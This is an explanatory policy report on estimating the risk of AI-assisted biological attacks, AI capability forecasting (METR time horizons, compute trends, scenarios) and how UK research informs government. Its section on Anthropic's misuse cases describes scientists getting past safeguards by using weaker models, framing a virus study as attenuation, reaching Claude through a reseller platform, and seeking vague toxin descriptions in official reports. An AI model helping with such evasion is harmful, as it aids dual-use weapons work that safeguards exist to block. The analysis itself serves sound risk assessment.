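These cases show that some people do want to use biological weapons, and that training matters. They do not give a usable rate for the event that worries policymakers most, a lone attacker starting an epidemic, because there is no known case of it. Even if the chance were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years. If it were 0.15 per cent a year, that chance would be 93 per cent. Fifty years without such an epidemic is therefore too little evidence to distinguish between Righetti's two scenarios, and by the usual statistical standard it rules out only a yearly risk above about 6 per cent.

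The record is also incomplete, because attempts that failed early may never have come to light and states have kept their programmes secret. Even a perfect count would need adjusting, because it would cover a period when nobody could ask a capable AI model for help.

According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the lack of attacks is that the work is technically difficult, which is also part of the reason people rarely attempt it. If so, AI that removes the difficulty could increase both attempts and successes. Another explanation is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, which could kill the attacker's own supporters. In that case, easier methods would matter much less. Past cases are consistent with both explanations.

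### What developers see on their own systems

AI companies can observe what people ask models to do, which neither history nor laboratory trials reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological work that could also support weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

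The first case began in May 2026, when an automated safeguard blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military research institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

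A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Because of the safeguards on stronger models, this person used only Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The safeguards did not block that request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved designing toxins by computer, mainly for medical purposes and with state support. In one, the researcher asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports.

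The five were working scientists, unlike the lone amateur in Righetti's model. Most had apparent links to state institutions, and they already had laboratories or colleagues who did. The cases are therefore better evidence about a group that Righetti's model, the best-known risk model, leaves out. They show that such scientists want access to leading AI models and that some will hide their identity or location to get it.

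The cases cannot show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can see only its own systems. In a 30-day check of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with significant dual-use potential. This figure helps, but nobody can turn it into a rate of attempts without knowing how many of the 35 were worrying and how many others the check missed.

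Anthropic's cases also do not measure uplift. A scientist who used AI to draft a grant application in an hour might have written an equally good one in a fortnight without it, and making a weapon takes much more than a grant application. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude-assisted biological threats are imminent. It concludes that companies should verify who their users are and reserve the most powerful biological capabilities for approved ones. That may be right, but Anthropic runs such programmes and competes with companies that have looser rules, so it would help if outsiders examined the underlying records.

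### What MI5 added

Intelligence agencies are supposed to know who wants to carry out an attack, which is the hardest factor to test. On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave his annual public assessment of threats. He warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that he also said the outcome he feared had not yet happened.

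McCallum announced that MI5 had set up an in-house AI Threat Assessment Centre during the year. The centre draws on AISI and other agencies. This arrangement makes sense because a risk estimate needs to cover both what a model enables people to do, which AISI can test, and whether anyone dangerous is trying to do it, which MI5 may know. If officials combine the two kinds of evidence well, they could produce better estimates than any outside researcher.

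The public statement is much weaker evidence than the centre's private work might be. It included no probability, and MI5 did not publish the intelligence behind it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) quotes McCallum's list of threats that the UK already faces "at scale": arson, sabotage, cyber attacks, coercion and violence. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) reports that McCallum said terrorists were seeking to use AI, but for reconnaissance and improved methods of attack, with drones as a new element. The speech shows that the head of MI5 takes the biological threat seriously enough to raise it in public, but not that MI5 has found anyone using AI to make a biological weapon.

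A security service also has an incentive to warn, because it would face severe criticism for missing an attack and very little for describing a danger that never arrived. This does not make McCallum wrong, but it is a reason to have his assessment checked, perhaps by a parliamentary committee with access to secret material.

### Do the numbers help?

Critics object that estimates like Righetti's make guesses look like measurements. A minister who hears "1 per cent a year" may forget that the range was 0.15 to 13 per cent, or that one input was a judgement about how many people in a million would want to start an epidemic. As Righetti acknowledges, predictions of very rare events are also hard to test against the past, and experts with similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

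Brown and Cox, two critics whom Righetti cites, raised a more fundamental problem with this kind of calculation in 2011. Engineers developed it for machines, but terrorists, unlike machines, can study the defences and change their plans. If a government makes one route harder, they may switch to another, so the chance of each kind of attack depends on the defences and cannot be looked up or held constant.

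Defenders of the numbers reply that every policy already contains an estimate. Whether a government spends nothing on a threat or imposes expensive controls, it is acting on an assumption about how high the risk is. They say that writing the estimate down lets other people find weak inputs and argue about them. Righetti has put a simple version of the model online so that readers can try their own assumptions.

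Describing probabilities in words can also hide large differences between them. UK intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which any probability up to about 5 per cent is a "remote chance". Righetti's central figures of 0.15 per cent and 1 per cent would both fit that description, although the higher figure implies about seven times as many deaths.

The reply is convincing as long as officials use the estimates for decisions that do not depend on the exact figure. If the increase in risk from an AI coach were only a hundredth of Righetti's central estimate, it would still cost about $1 billion a year by the same valuation. A safeguard that halved that increase would be worth having at any price below $500 million a year, and officials would not need to settle whether the true risk is ten times higher.

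Some decisions have a much closer balance of harms and benefits. Restricting a biological AI tool could delay new medicines, and the harm from that delay is also uncertain and could be as large as the harm the restriction prevents. The better choice may then change several times between the 5th percentile and the 95th, so a central estimate quoted without its range would mislead. Officials would do better to ask which input changes the decision and whether anyone could measure it in time. A larger laboratory trial might measure how many people are able to do the work. MI5 and its counterparts abroad probably hold the best available evidence on how many want to.

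## How do researchers project what AI will be able to do?

Governments can make much better use of an estimate of the risk from AI that can coach people through laboratory work if they have some idea when such AI will arrive. Researchers try to predict this by extending trends in test results and computing power, asking experts and writing scenarios. The best-measured trends are in software and cyber security, where the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every three to eight months, depending on who measured it and over what period. Laboratory biology has no comparable measure. Past forecasts have also both overestimated and underestimated progress, so any date for a biological capability should come with a range of several years.

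### Extending a trend in test results

The simplest projection plots past results against time and extends the line. Percentage scores are awkward for this because they cannot rise above 100, so METR instead measures a model's "time horizon" in hours. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

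METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model six attempts at every task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

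chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR calculates h for successive models and plots it against their release dates to find how long the horizon takes to double.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the web forum LessWrong, also quoted METR's estimate that GPT-5 would complete 25-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. The two figures imply that b is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 had about a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task. These figures average very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every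 time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a short horizon may therefore be reliable at a particular long task, which matters when officials are worried mainly about one task.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's next large estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

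In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and ones that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

AISI applies METR's method to cyber security. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter, and warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

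In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI cannot tell whether they belong to a new, faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024.

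### Small differences in doubling time

Over 24 months, the growth factor is 2^(24 ÷ d), where d is the doubling time in months. The table shows this factor for the published estimates of d and for two round figures, 5 and 12 months.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth over 24 months | A one-hour horizon becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | Illustrative | 4 times | 4 hours |
| 8 months | AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 times | 8 hours |
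| 196 days | METR, software, since 2019 | 13 times | 13 hours |
| 5 months | Illustrative | 28 times | 28 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 34 times | 34 hours |
| 131 days | METR, software, since 2023 | 48 times | 48 hours |
| 89 days | METR, software, since 2024 | About 300 times | About 300 hours |

A minister who relied on AISI's November estimate would have prepared for AI that could complete tasks 8 times as long in two years' time. Three months later, the same calculation gave 34 times. METR's three figures give increases ranging from 13 to about 300 times, even though they draw on many of the same measurements and differ mainly in the trend line's start date. A line that starts more recently shows a change of pace sooner, but it is based on fewer models, so one unusual model can distort it.

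The growth rates are still more dependable than the horizons themselves. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks and testing software. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent.

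Doubling the task length may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their time horizons in those years may overstate how fast they were improving. But METR's estimates kept rising quickly afterwards, from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of under four months.

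Critics worry most that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap equals a delay of about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the real delay could be longer.

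Other tests of realistic work give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees did not consider any of the results useful. But they rated recent attempts "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Models are improving at work that requires judgement, but nobody has a good measure of how fast.

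### Projecting computing power

Computing power, or compute, depends on chips, electricity and money, which analysts can count. The amount used to train a language model is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

where the parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and the unit of data is a token, a short piece of text. Analysts estimate the compute behind past models, extend the growth rate and check whether there will be enough chips and power to sustain it. They then use "scaling laws", which are observed relationships between compute and performance, to predict how much better the resulting models will be.

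*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of growth in AI training. Each year since 2010, the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled, while the number of parameters has grown 2.4-fold and the amount of data 2.6-fold. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase 16-fold in two years.

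Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After two years, 16 times as much compute would have the effect of 64 times as much, and a smaller developer could match today's leading models with a quarter of the compute they needed. The estimated cost of training the biology model AlphaFold 2 fell 20-fold in five years. A fixed compute threshold in law therefore goes out of date as more and more ordinary models exceed it and models below it gain capabilities that once required far more compute.

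Compute is a much better guide to general performance than to any specific skill. If, for example, a model's error in predicting text were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, using 16 times as much compute would cut that error by about 13 per cent. Nobody could tell from this whether the model could find the fault in a failed virology experiment. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that scaling laws are patterns in past data and could weaken, and that training figures leave out the compute models use while answering questions, which is now considerable.

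AI's own contribution to research also complicates projections. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. If this continues, projections based only on chips and power will underestimate how fast capabilities advance.

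### Asking experts

Where no trend exists, researchers can ask people for their judgement. In a careful exercise, they define an event precisely enough that everyone will later agree whether it happened. They choose participants with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record and ask each for a probability or a range of dates. Participants may then see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Researchers usually report the median, because a few extreme answers can't move it far.

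Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score each forecast, often with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.16. Luck plays a large part in any single result, so a forecaster's average score means little until it covers many questions.

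Forecasts of AI capabilities depend heavily on which experts make them. In its survey on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to consider 13 scenarios for what AI models might become able to do. Of the 46 experts, 78 per cent had a doctorate and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They were well placed to judge what a capability would mean for biological risk, but not necessarily when AI would acquire it, and most predicted that AI would succeed on the troubleshooting test years later than it did. It would make more sense to ask AI specialists about the timing and biologists about the consequences.

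Specialists in AI also misjudge the pace. The longest measured software horizon was about five hours on 14 January 2026, when Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. By early March, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

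Experts may also base their forecasts on trend lines. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) assumed, for planning purposes, that METR's time horizons would keep doubling every four months. If many experts do the same, their agreement with the trend does not independently confirm it.

### Writing scenarios

Scenario writers describe several plausible futures without picking the most likely. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, produced its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or contradictory ones, leaving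 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates that set and adds job losses as a sixth factor. Hobbs and colleagues used expert interviews and past trends to write four scenarios for 2030. The two sets are fairly similar.

| Pace of progress to 2030 | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues |
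| --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | No scenario | *Progress Stalls*: AI stays at about its 2025 level |
| Slows | *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | *Progress Slows*: AI does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Continues | *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*: AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | *Progress Continues*: AI does many computer-based tasks that take people a month |
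| Accelerates | *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *Progress Accelerates*: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. METR's figures have since shown that AI progress did not stall at the level it had reached by then, at least for software. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level of capability.

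The phrase "progress continues" also covers a wide range of speeds. A working month is about 160 hours, or 13 times the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6. If horizons kept doubling every four months, models would complete half of month-long software tasks by about mid-2027, well before 2030. Hobbs and colleagues were describing a much broader range of professional work, where progress may be slower, so 2030 is not necessarily wrong. But officials should not assume that this scenario continues the software trend.

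Scenarios are most useful for testing a policy before adopting it. To allow this, the Government Office for Science left any new UK government action out of its scenarios, and it asks each department to work out what every scenario would mean for its own area. A biosecurity team could use them to test a policy of relying on AI companies to refuse dangerous requests. In *Open Frontier*, a scenario that focuses on open-weight models, refusals would offer little protection because users could run capable models on their own computers. The team would then know that it needed a second safeguard, such as synthesis screening, even in a future where AI progress slows. The Government Office for Science concludes that AI's dual-use scientific abilities could cause significant harm even if they don't improve dramatically.

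Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities, so officials cannot tell how much to spend preparing for *Take-Off* compared with *Slow Burn*. Someone who already favours a policy can also choose the scenario that supports it. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong for biology, where a larger trial with current models would rule out some possibilities.

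### Why biology is harder to project

Researchers have not built enough long biology tasks to estimate a time horizon like METR's. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark created partly in response to this, found that existing biology benchmarks consist mostly of questions or isolated data analysis tasks. By contrast, one software benchmark has 20 projects that would each take an expert between 40 and 400 hours.

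Even with more tasks, laboratory work would be hard to measure in hours. Cells may take three days to grow but need only an hour of a scientist's attention. Counting this as a three-day task would make it look far harder than it is, but counting only the hour would leave out how long the scientist must wait to discover a mistake.

Laboratory trials are also slow. An evaluation on METR's software tasks takes one to two weeks, although METR can in principle run about 1,000 attempts in a day. The 153-person laboratory trial took more than a year and tested a single generation of models. Researchers would need several such trials to identify a trend, and by the time they had the results, the earliest would be about models that hardly anyone still used.

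Slow laboratory results may delay improvements in AI's biological abilities as well as measurements of them. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* observed that proving a result in biology or drug discovery can take months or years of laboratory work. AI may therefore improve more slowly on those problems than in software, though automated laboratories could produce results faster.

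Written biology tests produce results quickly, but their scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. On AISI's biology questions, the best models' scores rose from about 23 per cent in 2022 to about 61 per cent in 2025. Extending a straight line through these scores gives 99 per cent in 2028. Statisticians would normally extend the logarithm of the odds instead, because it has no upper limit, and this gives 89 per cent. Policymakers could not learn from either score how many people could complete the laboratory work.

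METR has found exponential growth similar to the software trend in several other fields, and AISI mentions mathematics, competitive programming and the use of ordinary computer programs. All of these involve work done on a computer. METR also found that time horizons differed widely between fields, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even if horizons grew at the same rate in every field, they would reach a given length at different times.

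The software trend is probably a reasonable guide to biology tasks done on a computer, such as operating a design tool or analysing data, but it is a poor guide to whether a novice can keep cells alive. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) described the changes in biological AI tools in early 2026 as "steady, incremental progress", although coding agents were making the tools easier to use. Officials would do better to project AI's abilities in computer work and laboratory work separately than to look for a single date when AI becomes dangerous in biology.

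### How past projections turned out

METR's horizon estimates have risen faster than its original trend projected. When METR published the trend in March 2025, horizons were doubling about every seven months and the leading model's was about an hour. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 2^(11 ÷ 7) hours, or about three, eleven months later. METR's estimate for February 2026 was 12 hours, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was above five.

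Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for a jump in 2025, as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but found by August that progress was only somewhat faster than before. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, had also predicted more progress than had occurred by that summer. A commenter in tdo's thread compared its forecast for SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, with what models had achieved.

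| Projection | Expected | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's trend, March 2025 | 3-hour horizon by February 2026 | About 12 hours | Too slow |
| AISI's cyber trend, November 2025 | Doubling every 8 months | New models well above the trend | Too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Probably too slow |
| Fast case described by ryan_greenblatt | 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
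| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month | Too fast |
| Virologists, on the 153-person trial | 40% of novices with AI would finish | 5% | Too high |

The three "too slow" results all missed the same burst of progress between late 2025 and early 2026, so they are closer to one large error than to three. Both "too fast" results concern the summer before the burst. The timing of changes in pace seems to have been harder to predict than the general direction of progress. People are also more likely to write about forecasts that went wrong, so these results are not a representative sample of forecasts.

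The virologists' error matters most for biological risk. Together with the experts' overly late forecast for the troubleshooting test, it suggests that AI will master written and computer-based biology sooner than biologists predict, but will improve what novices achieve in the laboratory later than they predict. Two cases are weak evidence for this pattern, and it may not hold for a model that gives better advice than those of mid-2025.

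### Working out when to act

A policy has to suit the AI that exists when it takes effect. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and apply, officials who begin in December 2026 are writing for the models of December 2028. On the round figures above, those models would complete software and cyber tasks 4, 8 or 28 times as long as today's models can. The recent increase was larger. According to the Government Office for Science, the leading software horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, an increase of about 180 times in roughly the two years such a law would take.

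Officials can also work backwards from a capability that would worry them. If AI would become dangerous at some kind of task once its horizon was 16 times as long as it is now, the horizon would have to double four times first.

| Doubling time | Capability arrives in | Latest start for a two-year law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 48 months | In 24 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | In 8 months |
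| 5 months | 20 months | 4 months ago |

Officials can use this table without deciding which row is right. In two of the three rows, drafting must begin within eight months, so an official who finds all three plausible has good reason to start soon. If new evidence then favoured the slowest row, the government could pause and keep its draft. The "16 times" is the weakest part of the calculation, because no one knows what horizon corresponds to a dangerous biological skill. Evidence linking the two, such as a laboratory trial with models of different strengths, would improve the estimate of the deadline more than a better figure for the doubling time would.

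Waiting for a leading model to demonstrate a dangerous capability would leave governments very little time to respond. AISI reported in late 2025 that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, a government that took two years to pass a law, starting on the day a closed model first showed the capability, would finish 16 to 20 months after anyone could download a model that had it. Work on measures that need new legislation, laboratories or trained inspectors therefore has to start on weaker evidence, while measures that companies or ministers can adopt within weeks, such as stricter safeguards on hosted models, can wait until the evidence is firmer.

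Publication delays also use up some of the lead time. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete were doubling every eight months, it would have grown almost fourfold in those 15 months. Regular short updates would suit this subject better than an occasional large study. NTI's *Risky Business* compares its horizon scans of new biological AI tools to a weather forecast that gives policymakers early notice of what is developing.

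Developers have the earliest information because they can test a model before outsiders know it exists. Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes estimating when their models will reach higher levels of risk. Regulators could keep those estimates and compare them with what happened, and within a year or two they would know which providers' estimates are reliable.

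## How does research reach decisions in the UK government?

UK ministers hear about AI and biological weapons from AISI, an international scientific report, parliamentary committees, expert panels and think tanks. In 2026 the government cited AISI's work, promised to consider legislation and put £100 million into a new laboratory. Its public documents do not show which findings, if any, changed those decisions. AISI shares much of its evidence privately, so research may have had far more influence than the documents suggest, or hardly any.

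### Citing research and acting on it

Officials can cite a study because it changed their decision or because it supports what they already planned, and the citation alone doesn't show which. Better evidence of influence would be a citation of a specific finding, a policy measure that addresses that finding, and some sign that officials would otherwise have acted differently.

The UK government's yearly progress report on biosecurity, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), contains a good example from outside AI. The public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders had made recommendations about hazardous materials. The government undertook to review how easily people can get plants that contain lethal toxins, and to consider regulation in line with those recommendations. Anyone can compare the inquiry's report with the undertaking and check later what ministers did.

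Evidence about outbreaks also has a visible effect. Fourteen departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, which combines government data with public information about diseases in people, animals and plants. Officials relied on it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. Outbreaks force officials to respond, which leaves a record. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that AI made possible, so officials have to decide whether to act on evidence about AI without a known attack to respond to.

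### AISI's testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which advises the UK government, described itself in October 2026 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a speech that month that it has more than a hundred technical experts.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it sent its results mainly to other parts of government and to AI companies. Its chemical and biological team still briefs companies, UK officials and allied governments directly. A company that learns of a weak safeguard can fix it before release, which reduces the risk without any change in UK policy. This kind of influence doesn't show up in laws and strategies, but it may be the most important kind AISI has.

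The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was AISI's first public overview. In a factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the UK government said the report would "cut through hype and misinformation". Its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the report as a source of hard numbers for a debate often based on speculation. Both descriptions are about improving public discussion, which is a reasonable aim but different from settling policy.

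Some of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) work bears more directly on ministers' choice of whether to restrict access to biological AI tools. On 26 October 2026 it published *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, which describes a test developed with SecureBio. Some developers of these tools release only part of the method or data, to protect a commercial advantage or limit misuse. The test measures whether coding agents can rebuild such a tool from what is public. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which officials would want to know before drafting a restriction.

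Being inside government lets AISI work with the security services, and MI5's new threat assessment centre draws on it. But the ministers who receive AISI's findings also control its budget, to which they added £120 million in October 2026. This might make AISI hesitate to publish a result that undermines current policy. There is no public sign that it has done so, though outsiders would be unlikely to see one.

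### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to get a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Independent experts write the text, and AISI provides the staff who organise the work.

An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD comments on the report. Bengio and colleagues state in their November 2025 update that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the report endorses no particular policy. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. They have less power to weaken the AI report, but they are also less committed to its conclusions.

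The 2026 edition reported that some developers had added safeguards as a precaution, that few biological AI tools had any, and that AI's effect on the overall risk remained substantially uncertain. A minister could reasonably use those findings to justify more research, a law on biological tools or a decision to wait. The report deliberately leaves that choice to governments, so it will rarely be possible to show that it changed a particular policy. Its influence is more likely to be visible in which questions officials stop debating. In 2023 it was still unclear whether chatbots added anything to web search. By 2026 a department that claimed they added nothing to a novice's written work would have had to explain why it disagreed with an assessment its own government had helped commission.

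Shorter updates between editions, including two in the autumn of 2025, are meant to keep the report current. Even so, the 2026 edition necessarily describes research on models that developers have since replaced.

### What Parliament heard

Parliamentary committees are the easiest channel to follow because they publish transcripts. *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) is the transcript of a session that the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee held on 30 April 2024 for an inquiry into engineering biology, the design of biological systems for practical uses. Viscount Stansgate asked how plausible it was that a non-state group could engineer a biological weapon, and whether AI would make it easier.

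Sophie Rose, of the think tank CLTR, replied that RAND and OpenAI had run "excellent studies" of the question. Rose said the studies found that AI "did not appear to be particularly helpful" in planning an attack. Rose added that planning was only one stage, and that a chatbot might help more by troubleshooting experiments as people carried them out.

The summary was fair for a spoken answer, but it made inconclusive results sound more like evidence that AI did not help much. Neither study found a statistically significant effect, but both were too small to rule out a modest one. Rose's point about troubleshooting has held up better, since models have gone on to do well on AISI's written tests of troubleshooting.

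A transcript is also not updated when new research comes out. A peer who looks up the session today will find an accurate account of what two studies found about models from 2023, but no warning that the evidence has since changed. Committees can call new witnesses, but an inquiry usually ends when the committee publishes its report and the government replies.

The same session shows how hard it is to trace influence, even with a full transcript. Rose told the committee that the government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy needed more specific milestones and enough money to carry it out. The other witness, Piers Millett of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, wanted deadlines like the 180-day limits in the US executive order on AI then in force. The government's later progress reports list commitments for the following 12 months. Ministers may have listened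 to these witnesses, listened to others who asked for the same thing, or adopted an ordinary way of managing a long strategy.

### Panels, think tanks and universities

At that hearing, a committee member introduced both witnesses as members of the new Biosecurity Leadership Council, which links scientists with government and security officials. Millett explained that researchers worried about a colleague, or about someone asking odd questions, could previously contact an anonymous police line, but the threshold for using it was high. The council gave them somewhere to raise concerns informally, and it also advised on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

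Such a council passes on warnings and practical knowledge that would never appear in a journal. It has to do some of this in private, because few people would report a colleague at an open meeting. Its value is therefore hard to judge from outside, and Millett is not a neutral source, because he belonged to the body he was describing.

A separate body, the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, advises on how to develop biotechnology safely. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it. In July 2026, the UK government reported that a second group of outside experts had joined the panel, and that it would keep using the panel to develop policy and look ahead for new risks. It did not name the experts or describe any advice they had given, although it noted in the same document that the minutes of a new taskforce on water and public health are on its website. Even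 a short, delayed account of the biotechnology panel's advice would let readers compare what the experts recommended with what ministers did.

A group of the government's chief scientific advisers meets every quarter to discuss chemical, biological and radiological security, with a remit to challenge policy as well as advise on it. Senior officials from across government also meet quarterly to review the strategy. None of these meetings is public, but if a test result has ever changed a UK policy on AI and biology, the change may well have happened at one of them.

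Think tanks and university groups supply evidence to most of these channels. CLTR has published recommendations on biological AI tools, given evidence to the Lords and had a staff member on the leadership council. SecureBio builds tests with AISI. Using several channels is an efficient way for a small field to reach government, but it can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, a minister might read about RAND's 2024 trial, which had only 36 participants, in a think tank's briefing, a committee transcript and an official's literature summary.

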